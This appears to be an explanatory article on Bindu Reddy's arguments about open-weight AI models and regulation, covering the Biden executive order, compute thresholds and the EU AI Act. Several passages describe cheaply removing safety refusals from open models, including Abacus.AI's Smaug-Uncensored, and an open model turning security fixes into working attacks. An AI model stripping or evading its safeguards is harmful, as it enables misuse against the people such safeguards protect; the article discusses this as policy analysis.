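# Bindu Reddy on federal and international AI regulation

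## Who Bindu Reddy is and why she defends open models

Bindu Reddy is the chief executive and co-founder of Abacus.AI, a San Francisco company that sells access to AI models and builds AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for businesses. She was previously head of product for Google Apps, then ran Post Intelligence, a start-up that Uber bought, and later led the group at Amazon Web Services that launched Amazon Personalize and Amazon Forecast. She has about 192,000 followers and 17,600 posts on X, according to SuperX, a service that tracks accounts. She is one of the better-known advocates for making the most capable AI models open.

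### What "open" means, and what Abacus.AI gains from it

An AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the file and customers pay to send the model requests. Reddy usually calls open-weight models "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for models whose developers also publish the training data and code, which few developers do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

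Most of the models in dispute are foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers use to build many applications. Few companies can afford to train a leading one from scratch. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data, usually costs a small fraction as much, so many more companies can afford it.

Abacus.AI does this with its Smaug models, which it announced in September 2026 in the press release *Abacus.AI Launches the Smaug Line of Open-Weight Models* (2026). According to the company's page *Open-Source Generative AI*, Smaug Flash is a fine-tune of DeepSeek V4 Flash, Smaug Mini of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and Smaug Agentic of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. For Smaug Flash, the engineers adjusted only the matrices in the model's attention layers, which relate each piece of a text to the others. They merged the changes back into the model, so it runs on any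 system that already runs the original. In the company's own tests, this raised the score on a set of agentic coding tasks from 46.8 to 61.1. The same method raised the much larger Kimi K3's score only from 62.2 to 64.6, and on another coding benchmark the fine-tuned model scored slightly below its base. Most of the ability therefore comes from the laboratory that trained the base model, and Abacus.AI gets it simply by downloading the weights.

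So Reddy has a financial interest in the question. All the Smaug models are built on Chinese base models, and a rule against Chinese open-weight models, of the kind some in Washington have proposed, would affect all of them. Duties on anyone who modifies a model could also apply to her company. But Abacus.AI also sells a $10-a-month subscription to more than a hundred models, including the closed Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it would still have something to sell if closed models displaced open ones entirely. It most needs a choice of suppliers and low prices. Her financial interest doesn't make her arguments wrong, but it is a reason to check them against figures that someone else collected, which exist for several of them.

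### Her case

Reddy states her general view most fully in *Bindu Reddy, CEO of Abacus.AI*, White's interview with her on the technology news site GeekWire. The interview is promotional. White introduces her in marketing language and asks friendly questions, and according to a disclaimer at the end, GeekWire's newsroom had no part in it. It is still useful because she argues at some length and commits to a forecast.

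One of her arguments is about cost. She tells White that the most important benchmark in 2026 is the cost of completing a particular task, rather than the price of a token (the word-fragment in which developers bill for text). A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it takes unnecessary steps or has to try again. She prefers Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 for the hardest reasoning, and thinks companies would run a thousand times as many agents if it were cheaper.

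The best test of this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a ratio of about 45 to 1. In a stronger pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. Counting only tasks that both models always solve leaves out those where the cheaper model fails and its lower price is of little use. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that is older and weaker than Opus 4.5.

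Other prices fit the same pattern. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported that the three best open-weight models of April cost between one-sixth and half as much as leading closed ones. The lower prices seem to be attracting buyers. The chief executive of the software company Kong told Axios in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that open-weight use had surged because flagship models are "too expensive". But the discount is smaller for the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest as of early December 2026, launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog. Reddy's cost argument is strong for routine work but much weaker for the work she herself gives to Opus.

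She also warns that a company relying only on closed models lets its provider dictate price, terms of service and strategy, and she compares the danger to the hold that mobile app stores have over developers. She advises companies to use several models: Kimi for agentic coding, DeepSeek for everyday jobs and Qwen as a base for fine-tuning. They should not depend on a single basket, she says, "whether that basket is closed-source or open-source". Abacus.AI sells what she recommends, but the advice is still sensible. AISI, which has nothing to sell, lists among the benefits of open weights that a provider cannot change or withdraw a model once a customer holds a copy.

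The worry about monopoly is related to a common charge in AI politics, regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to their own advantage. Testing, reporting and legal review cost roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a large firm can easily bear a burden that would ruin a small one, and may therefore welcome it. Opponents of SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, made similar arguments. Open weights add a further difficulty. A developer cannot supervise copies it no longer controls, so a rule requiring supervision may amount to a ban. In the GeekWire interview, Reddy talks about monopolies but does not accuse anyone of capture.

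Reddy argues that if American laboratories stay closed while Chinese ones give their models away, developers everywhere will build on Chinese models, and talent, investment and eventually the standing of the dollar will follow. The claim about developers is well supported. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that all ten of the highest-scoring open-weight models came from laboratories based in China, and her own company's newest products are built on Chinese models. The predictions about talent, investment and the dollar are speculation.

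Reddy discusses safety only briefly. She says she was at first sympathetic to the concerns, but that the predicted disasters have not arrived even though models far stronger than GPT-3, which OpenAI "once deemed 'too dangerous' to release", are free to download. (The model OpenAI held back in 2019 was GPT-2.) This is some evidence against predictions of catastrophe from models of that size, but little evidence about future models, because people fear a level of ability that earlier models did not have. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The report is listed first on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Although this was a demonstration and not a disaster, it means that the lack of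 disasters so far is quickly becoming a weaker argument.

Openness also makes safeguards easy to remove, as Abacus.AI itself has done with Smaug-Uncensored, a fine-tune of Qwen3.8 27B that refuses almost nothing. Refusals of harmless but risky-looking prompts fell from 45.2% to 2.3%, and the share of politically censored questions that it answered factually rose from 44.9% to 90.3%. Most people would consider both changes improvements. But the company also says that the model keeps no hard-line refusals and that anyone who offers it to users must add a safety layer, which someone who wants the model for an attack will not do.

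### The forecast

Reddy told White that open models would likely match "today's Opus 4.5 performance" within six months and that the gap was closing every month, but one of these claims held up better than the other.

The interview is undated, but Reddy most likely gave it between 27 January and 5 February 2026. She calls Kimi K2.5 arguably the best open model available, and Moonshot released it on 27 January, according to Epoch AI's table of models and their capability scores. She also treats Opus 4.5 as Anthropic's best model, and Anthropic replaced it with Opus 4.6 on 5 February. Her deadline would therefore fall at the end of July or in the first days of August.

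Open models matched Opus 4.5 ahead of the deadline. Kimi K2.6, released with open weights on 20 April, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, but the error ranges overlap too widely to say with confidence that Kimi K2.6 passed it. Other evaluators reached similar results, also before the deadline. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scores slightly higher than Opus 4.5 on Epoch's index. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.5 directly, though only on hacking, and GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 in a simulated network attack.

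She deserves some credit for the forecast, but the target was close. Kimi K2.5, already out when she spoke, scores 148.2 on the same index, less than two points short and within the margin of error. In January, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro already scored higher than Opus 4.5 on that index. She praised Opus 4.5 for its reliability in "mission-critical" reasoning, however, which a general index captures poorly. Open models may also look better on public tests than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis drawing on 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions, where developers cannot train on the answers. An open model 8 to 10 months behind Opus 4.5 would match it between late July and late September of 2026, so by that stricter standard her forecast could have proved right or wrong.

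The claim that the gap closes every month was less accurate. Closed models kept improving while open models were catching up with Opus 4.5. In Epoch's table, the best closed model led Kimi K2.5 by about 6 points at the end of January. By late April, with GPT-5.5 Pro out, the lead over Kimi K2.6 was nearly 8 points. Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from around three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026.

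In the most recent general measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, which rather supports Reddy's complaint about American laboratories. These figures depend heavily on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap will keep growing by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka also leaves out unreleased closed models, so the true gap is probably larger.

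Comparing lags at release avoids part of that problem. By Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November. The lag has shrunk since DeepSeek-R1, but only to about what it was for Llama. In the 17-benchmark analysis, however, the gap is smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, which has the longest of these four lags in Raschka's figures. The measures do not agree well enough to support either "closing every month" or "widening".

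For regulation, the general gap between open and closed models may matter less than the gap in dangerous abilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported for Epoch AI in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's July figure was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed at least on its tests. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before anyone can download the same abilities without the safeguards. If Reddy is right that the gap is closing, defenders will have less time, so her best argument for relying on open models is also an argument for regulating them.

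### Reading her on policy

The GeekWire interview is about business and geopolitics and doesn't mention any specific law. Reddy's recorded opinions on regulation are mostly in posts on X, including a point-by-point response to President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Several of these posts reach readers through critics who quoted them to rebut them. Critics pick the lines that are easiest to attack, and posts leave out qualifications that she might have added in an essay. Writing for an audience on X also encourages bluntness. The most-viewed posts that SuperX displays for her account are a complaint about hostility to Elon Musk's politics, with 51 million views, one about CNN, and a joke that billions in AI spending had produced beautiful cat videos. It is fair to hold Reddy to the wording of a post, since she chose it, but a sweeping sentence there is weaker evidence of a worked-out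 position than the same sentence in testimony to Congress. Her silence on a law is no evidence of what she thinks about it.

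## Her objections to the Biden executive order of 2023

President Biden signed his AI order on 30 October 2023, and Bindu Reddy posted a numbered list of objections on X, calling the order "a bit ridiculous and pretty hard to enforce". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reprinted her post in a round-up of reactions and replied to each point. He is not neutral, since he thinks advanced AI could kill everyone and says he doesn't want open models to keep up with the leading closed ones. The order is public, so readers can check both Reddy's and Mowshowitz's claims against it.

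### What the order required

Most of Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which runs to roughly 20,000 words, directs federal agencies to write reports, guidelines and plans. Very little of it bound private companies. The main exception was section 4.2, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty on developers applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that no open model had come near.

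Reddy was probably responding to the White House's fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), rather than to the order itself. Her first point repeats the fact sheet's phrase "any foundation model that poses a serious risk to national security", whereas the order has a longer and more careful definition. The fact sheet makes the order sound stricter than it was, so the White House deserves some of the blame for what she got wrong.

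### "Serious risk to national security"

Reddy asked how anyone would determine that a model poses such a risk. She added that if the worry was misinformation, Twitter, YouTube and Meta were far more dangerous than models that "merely generate content, not distribute or amplify it".

A good argument supports the first part. A company needs to know whether a legal duty applies before it pays to train a model, but it may only find out what the model can do afterward. The order's definition doesn't help much. It covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well at seriously risky tasks, or that someone could "easily" modify to do so. The definition gives three examples, but it doesn't specify how well a model must perform or how easy the modification must be.

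The objection fails against the reporting duty itself, though. While the interim threshold applied, a developer could calculate whether it had to report, without anyone having to judge how risky the model was. The objection has more force against later rules, since Commerce could replace the number with something vaguer, and Congress could have borrowed the definition for a statute with real penalties. The definition also became outdated. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has too few parameters to meet the definition but beat the much larger Llama 2 70B, which has enough, on a number of benchmarks.

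Misinformation isn't among the three examples, which are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. Her point about distribution doesn't apply to them. Instructions for a biological weapon can do great damage with only one reader, without the large audience that a false news story needs.

Mowshowitz similarly replies that people can act on a model's output or spread it themselves. He is less convincing on vagueness. He says the government would judge the risk itself, as it does with other threats, and that nobody thinks fraud's lack of a precise technical definition means we should do without laws against it. But courts mostly apply fraud law after the fact, whereas a developer has to decide in advance whether to file a report, so the threshold is a better answer to Reddy than his argument is.

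### Watermarking

"All AI-generated content has to be watermarked?" Reddy asked, adding that "we may as well kill vision AI" if anyone enforced it. She wondered whether businesses could still use AI images in their marketing.

The order did not require this, and neither did the fact sheet, which promised only "guidance" that federal agencies would use for their own communications. Section 4.5 gave Commerce 240 days to report on existing methods for labelling and detecting AI content, then 180 days to write guidance on them. The White House budget office then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label what the government itself publishes. If everyone had used all the time available, the last step would have come 600 days after the order, five months after President Trump revoked it. Another clause called for advice to agencies on "reasonable steps to watermark or otherwise label" the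 output of generative AI. The order came closest to burdening private firms when it told the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider amending them, which might eventually have affected companies that sell to the government.

A watermark also would not have stopped anyone from using AI images in an advertisement. The order defines watermarking as embedding information in an output to verify where it came from, and the mark need not be visible. Mowshowitz calls Reddy's complaint "bizarre hyperbole" and says even a real requirement would add only a small and falling cost.

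He is right about marketing, but Reddy missed a much better objection. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani point out in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that a duty to ensure that all generated content carries a watermark would be impossible to meet for a model with open weights. Anyone could remove the watermark by modifying the model or the software around it, so the duty would amount to a ban on open models while adding only a modest expense for closed ones. In his close reading of the order, Mowshowitz noted that it did not yet require watermarks but thought the clear expectation was to require them later. Reddy was wrong about the order, but she would have had a strong case against the rule that Mowshowitz expected to follow it.

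### Tests, fine-tuned versions and foreign models

Third, she wrote that some agency was apparently going to develop tests that AI models would have to pass. She asked how the agency would enforce them, whether every fine-tuned version of an open model would also have to pass, and what would happen if a company outside the United States posted a model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open weights.

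Reddy's premise is false, because the order contained no test that a model had to pass. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for red-teaming, and it told developers above the threshold to report their results. Until NIST finished, they had to report only the results of relevant tests they had chosen to run, for example on whether the model made biological weapons easier to acquire. A company could release a model that did very badly, provided it told the government. Reddy's mistake is understandable, because the White House promised "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing to ensure safety before public release" in its fact sheet, which sounds like a test that models had to pass.

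Mowshowitz doesn't correct her, although elsewhere in the same article he insists that the order only asks companies to file reports. Instead, he defends the testing regime he would like to see. He guesses that lightly fine-tuned versions would not need their own test, because the test of the original should already cover anything someone could do to it with up to about 1% of the original training computation. If no open model above some level of ability could pass such a test, there could be no open models above that level, which he says is "the whole point."

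Mowshowitz's reply supports Reddy's case more than his own. Removing the refusals from a downloaded model is cheap, so a sufficiently capable open model will fail any test that allows for every cheap modification. Mowshowitz is a commentator, not a regulator, and he may be right that such models would be too dangerous to release. But he welcomed the order partly because he hoped it would lead to rules like this, and Reddy could reasonably oppose it because it might.

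Narayanan and colleagues concluded that developers who fine-tune an open model would not have to register the result. They saw this as a limitation of the order, since fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal. It was good news for companies like Reddy's, which fine-tune other firms' models. However, the threshold applied to "any model that was trained using" more than the stated amount of computation, and one could argue that a fine-tuned model's total includes the computation used to train its base model. The question had no practical importance in 2023 because every open model was far below the threshold.

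Her question about foreign companies pointed to a real gap in the reporting requirements. The permanent reporting rule that Commerce proposed in September 2024 applied to "covered U.S. persons", according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreigners who rent American computers to train very large models. But a foreign company that trained a model at home and then uploaded the weights would have had nothing to report.

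Mowshowitz presumes that both the foreign company and Hugging Face would be breaking an American testing law, and that Hugging Face would be responsible for keeping illegal models off its website. That might work for the website, but NTIA notes that people who have downloaded weights can share them by other means, and that the French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The agency also concedes that if other countries capable of building such models don't restrict them, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. This objection looks stronger now than when Reddy made it, since Chinese laboratories have come to dominate open-weight AI. But the objection is that American rules alone would achieve little, and someone who accepts it could just as well conclude that the rules should be international.

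### Privacy

Reddy argued in her last numbered point that the order's privacy language would "cripple AI models compared to Search". She wrote that Google's search engine would recognise a face for her, while GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, would not. She thought existing privacy laws were sufficient.

This objection is the weakest of the four. Section 9, on privacy, required federal agencies to examine the personal information they buy from data brokers, ask the public how to improve their privacy assessments, and fund research on techniques that protect personal data. It placed no duty on companies that develop AI models. The order also can't have caused GPT-4V's refusal to identify faces, since OpenAI had already built in that refusal when Reddy complained about it.

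The order's text doesn't support the contrast with search engines. It defines AI as any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that humans set, and a search engine's ranking system plainly does that. Mowshowitz thought the definition was terrible, in part because it was so broad. He otherwise holds similar views to Reddy on privacy. He shares her scepticism about mandatory protections and finds the refusal to recognise faces annoying and rather silly, though he would tolerate it as a precaution. After reading the whole order, he dismissed its privacy section as "all talk".

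### Was it good for OpenAI?

Many opponents of the order thought it favored the largest AI companies. *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, published in the newsletter Hardcore Software, called it "a clear case of regulatory capture". Another critic in Mowshowitz's round-up, Kevin Fisher, described "a giant document written by OpenAI and a few others". Reddy disagreed, writing, "If anything, this isn't good for OpenAI." She wrote that the order could harm developers of foundation models, especially vision models, in the long run, while making search engines more powerful.

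Mowshowitz was delighted to find a firm opponent of regulation saying this. Reddy's reasoning mistakenly assumes that the order left search engines alone, but her conclusion is more plausible than the capture story. People usually worry about capture because compliance burdens small firms most, but this order put its reporting duties only on companies able to pay for enormous training runs. It also told agencies to promote competition in AI and encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers. But the cost to OpenAI was trivial. As an employee of the image-generation company Midjourney remarked, a single report is nothing to a firm that spends $50 million on a training run. The order probably had little effect on OpenAI either way.

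The capture theory depends on later steps, such as the threshold staying fixed while computing gets cheaper, or the registry turning into a licensing system. These were reasonable fears. Narayanan and colleagues, who favour openness, also warned that the registry might lead to licensing or liability, but they still judged the order good for openness on balance. They had sorted the policies that might affect open models into six groups and found provisions from five of them in the order. The missing group was licensing and liability, which they considered the most hostile to open models, since a developer who is liable for whatever strangers do with its weights will not release them.

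They also liked how often the order tried to protect the likely targets of an attack instead of restricting the model. For instance, it called for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers' purchases, and for the government to use AI to find and fix flaws in its own software. They complained that the order did not make developers disclose their training data and offered little support for open research. Their assessment is more useful than Reddy's because it separates what the order did from what agencies might later do with it.

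A much harsher claim, that the order was "essentially banning" fully open models with more than 10 billion parameters, is sometimes misattributed to Reddy. It comes from a critic named Varun, whose post follows hers in Mowshowitz's article, and some copies of the article omit the line that introduces him. The claim is also wrong. Developers above the order's reporting threshold had to report what they did to protect their weights, and a developer that had published its weights could have reported that.

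### Her near-term prediction

Reddy's overall verdict was that the order "won't make any difference in the near term". For open models she was right.

She was less right that the order would be hard to enforce, though other critics shared her doubt. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leaders react to White House executive order on AI*, thought it unclear how far agencies could stretch their legal authority. But the reporting duty rested on a law that explicitly allows the president to obtain information from companies, and Commerce used it. According to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), on 26 January 2024, within the order's 90-day deadline, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In a small example of the growth in reporting duties that opponents feared, the proposal would have replaced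 this survey with quarterly reports covering the past three months and plans for the next six. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven reports in a row with nothing new.

The order's effect on open models depended mostly on section 4.6, which the fact sheet did not mention. It required Commerce to consult the public on models with widely available weights and recommend a policy. Reddy had dismissed the passages on hiring and open source as "feel good" language. Nine months later, after a consultation that drew 332 comments, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". This was about as favourable a result as she could have expected from a government worried about AI risk. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It credited open models with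 spreading control of the market beyond a few large developers and warned that restrictions could push talent and investment abroad, which is close to what Reddy argued in her 2026 GeekWire interview. In a summary of the report, NTIA (2024) presented its recommendations as support for making powerful models widely available.

The agency left open the possibility of restricting open models later, including through licensing or outright bans on release. It wanted the government to track how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. It reasoned that a restriction works best if it is imposed before a dangerous ability appears in an open model. It also recommended criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights. This recommendation fell short of requiring a model to pass a test, but it was much closer to the regime Reddy described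 than anything in the order itself.

The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had signed it less than fifteen months earlier, so nobody found out whether it would have gone further. In his own AI order of June 2026, Trump stated that it authorised no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of models, according to NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). Reddy's short-term prediction therefore came true, partly because of the election, but her warning about long-run harm to model developers was never properly tested.

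## Compute thresholds, the EU AI Act and US policy since January 2025

Bindu Reddy has no known post or interview on the EU AI Act, compute thresholds, the revocation of the Biden order, the July 2025 AI Action Plan, limits on state AI laws or bans on Chinese models. Her 2023 questions about the Biden order are still useful for testing later rules, especially in Europe, where binding ones now exist, but she has not made this comparison herself, so it is an inference.

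### Drawing the line at a number

Reddy asked how anyone would determine that a model poses a serious risk. The US and the EU both started with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. The Biden order's interim threshold was 10^26 FLOP, and the EU AI Act's is 10^25, a tenth as much. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe these thresholds as a proxy, an easy way to identify models that might be dangerous so that regulators can examine them more closely.

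A developer can estimate the number before training starts, by multiplying the model's parameters by the tokens in its training data and then by six. Each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

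6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU threshold and less than half the American one. The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for any one token, which in many newer models are a fraction of the total. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion at a time.

Crossing a compute threshold has greater consequences in Europe than it did in the United States. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain that Europe modelled the law on its product safety rules, which are unfamiliar to many Americans. The Act sets separate duties for developers of foundation models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models". *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* puts the threshold for this group at roughly 10^23 FLOP, for models that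 perform many kinds of task. Developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and open-source models are exempt from some of them, as Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) explains.

The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and the open-source exemption does not apply to it. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Meta released Llama 3.1 before the duties began, so it has until August 2027 to comply.

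This is much closer to what Reddy feared in 2023 than anything in the Biden order, which required only reports. Europe has no official pass mark either, but the European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and it can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Her complaint about vagueness also has some force here. The threshold makes most developers' status clear, but a developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model is harmless, and the Commission can impose the strict duties on a model below it, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users.

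### Is the number any good?

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and a well-known machine learning teacher, objected to the Biden order's threshold as soon as it appeared. He argued that computing keeps getting cheaper, so small companies with no compliance staff would eventually cross a threshold meant for large ones. He also expected the reporting duties to grow. He would rather have governments regulate AI applications than the underlying models.

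His first point has held up well in Europe. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to use its power to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. The cost of reaching the threshold has also fallen. By a rough calculation, 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, which costs about $14 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That excludes staff and failed experiments and is more than most start-ups can spend, but plenty of companies besides Google and OpenAI could afford it.

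The same dispute reached Congress in October 2026, over a draft safety bill that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI czar, wrote on X that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and called it "Anthropic-written". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports only his side, so it is weak evidence of who wrote the bill or how far it would reach. Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, since Meta passed it in 2024. "Most of Silicon Valley" seems exaggerated, because most start-ups build on models that others trained and will never come near the threshold.

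Regulators could keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, but they would then stop checking models that are just as capable as the ones they used to check. This is because a given level of ability gets cheaper to reach as computing prices fall and developers learn to get more out of each operation. Raising the threshold is fine if the main worry is unfamiliar abilities, which will probably show up first in the largest models. It makes much less sense if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to talk an amateur through making a pathogen. In that case the threshold should arguably fall over time, which would make Ng's problem worse.

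Pistillo and Villalobos examine several ways around a threshold, including fine-tuning, enlarging an existing model, and distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model to imitate an expensive one. A developer can also use more computation when the model answers a question, which improves the answers without adding to the training total.

Still, a compute threshold is a sensible first filter, since the great majority of developers never have to deal with the regulator. Ng's alternative works well for a bank that uses AI to approve loans, because the bank is easy to find and sue. It does much less about someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital's network. No company is running an application that a government could regulate, and after the developer releases the model, there is no one else the government could ask to check for the danger. But regulators shouldn't use the threshold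 to decide how dangerous a model is, and the EU is right to let developers contest it.

### Fine-tuned versions and watermarks in Europe

Reddy asked whether every fine-tuned version of an open model would need its own test. The EU now has a clear rule that should please companies like hers. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and even then the provider's duties cover only the modification. Developers rarely publish exact training figures, as HumanXAI (2026) notes, so a modifier who can't find or estimate the figure uses a default of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the 10^23 that marks a general-purpose model. For originals above the stricter threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the default is a third of that threshold.

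These limits are generous. Abacus.AI's Smaug Mini is a fine-tune of a model with 27 billion parameters. By the same six-times formula, and assuming that the model uses all its parameters for every token, Abacus.AI would have to train it on about 200 billion tokens to reach the lower default. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far fewer. For comparison, OpenAI trained all of GPT-3 on about 300 billion. Keeping count of compute is also easy, since Amazon offers SageMaker customers a free tool that they can switch on with a single setting to produce records for an auditor.

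The rule is much weaker as a safety measure. Mowshowitz guessed that a test of the original model would cover modifications using up to about 1% of its training compute, far below the rule's one-third limit. Removing a model's refusals takes very little compute, so the person who does it takes on no new duties as a model provider, even though the modified model may be more dangerous than the original. The EU has in effect protected small developers by leaving this gap open. The original developer of a very large model is supposed to consider such misuse in its risk assessment, but it can't do much about it after releasing the weights.

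The EU has also done roughly what Reddy thought Biden was doing about watermarks. Companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video must ensure that software can detect the output as AI-made. Open-source systems are not exempt. The mark can be invisible, but anyone who publishes an image that would pass as an authentic picture of a real person, place or event generally has to tell viewers that it is artificial. The marking rule does not cover tools that only help with ordinary editing.

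The EU's marking duty mostly avoids the ban on open models that Narayanan and colleagues had warned of. It applies to the provider of a finished system, such as an image-generating app, and requires only what is technically feasible. A laboratory that publishes only a model's weights has not necessarily provided such a system. As a result, someone who wants unmarked fakes can run an open model at home, so the marks will mainly appear on content from people who did not intend to deceive anyone.

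The marking duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act until 2027. Heesen and Ekstrand (2025) write in *EU proposal to delay parts of its AI Act* that the proposal followed intense pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration. It gave systems already on sale until February 2027 to comply with the marking duty, but the European Parliament and the member states shortened this to 2 December 2026 in the deal they reached in May. New systems got no extra time. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, got longer delays, to December 2027 and August 2028. The main duties on foundation models were not delayed.

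### Washington after the Biden order

American policy moved the other way. Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and that July the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The plan encouraged developers to release open models, which Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, counted among the plan's market-driven policies. In December 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order against state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and called for a federal law to override them, since an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Sacks defended the order by arguing that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution leaves to the federal government. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers volunteer their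 most advanced models for government testing. Politico's headline, *Trump signs downsized AI order after weeks of reversals*, suggests that the White House had considered something stronger. In its stated policy, the federal government was friendlier to open models than at any time since Reddy wrote her post.

### Chinese models on American computers

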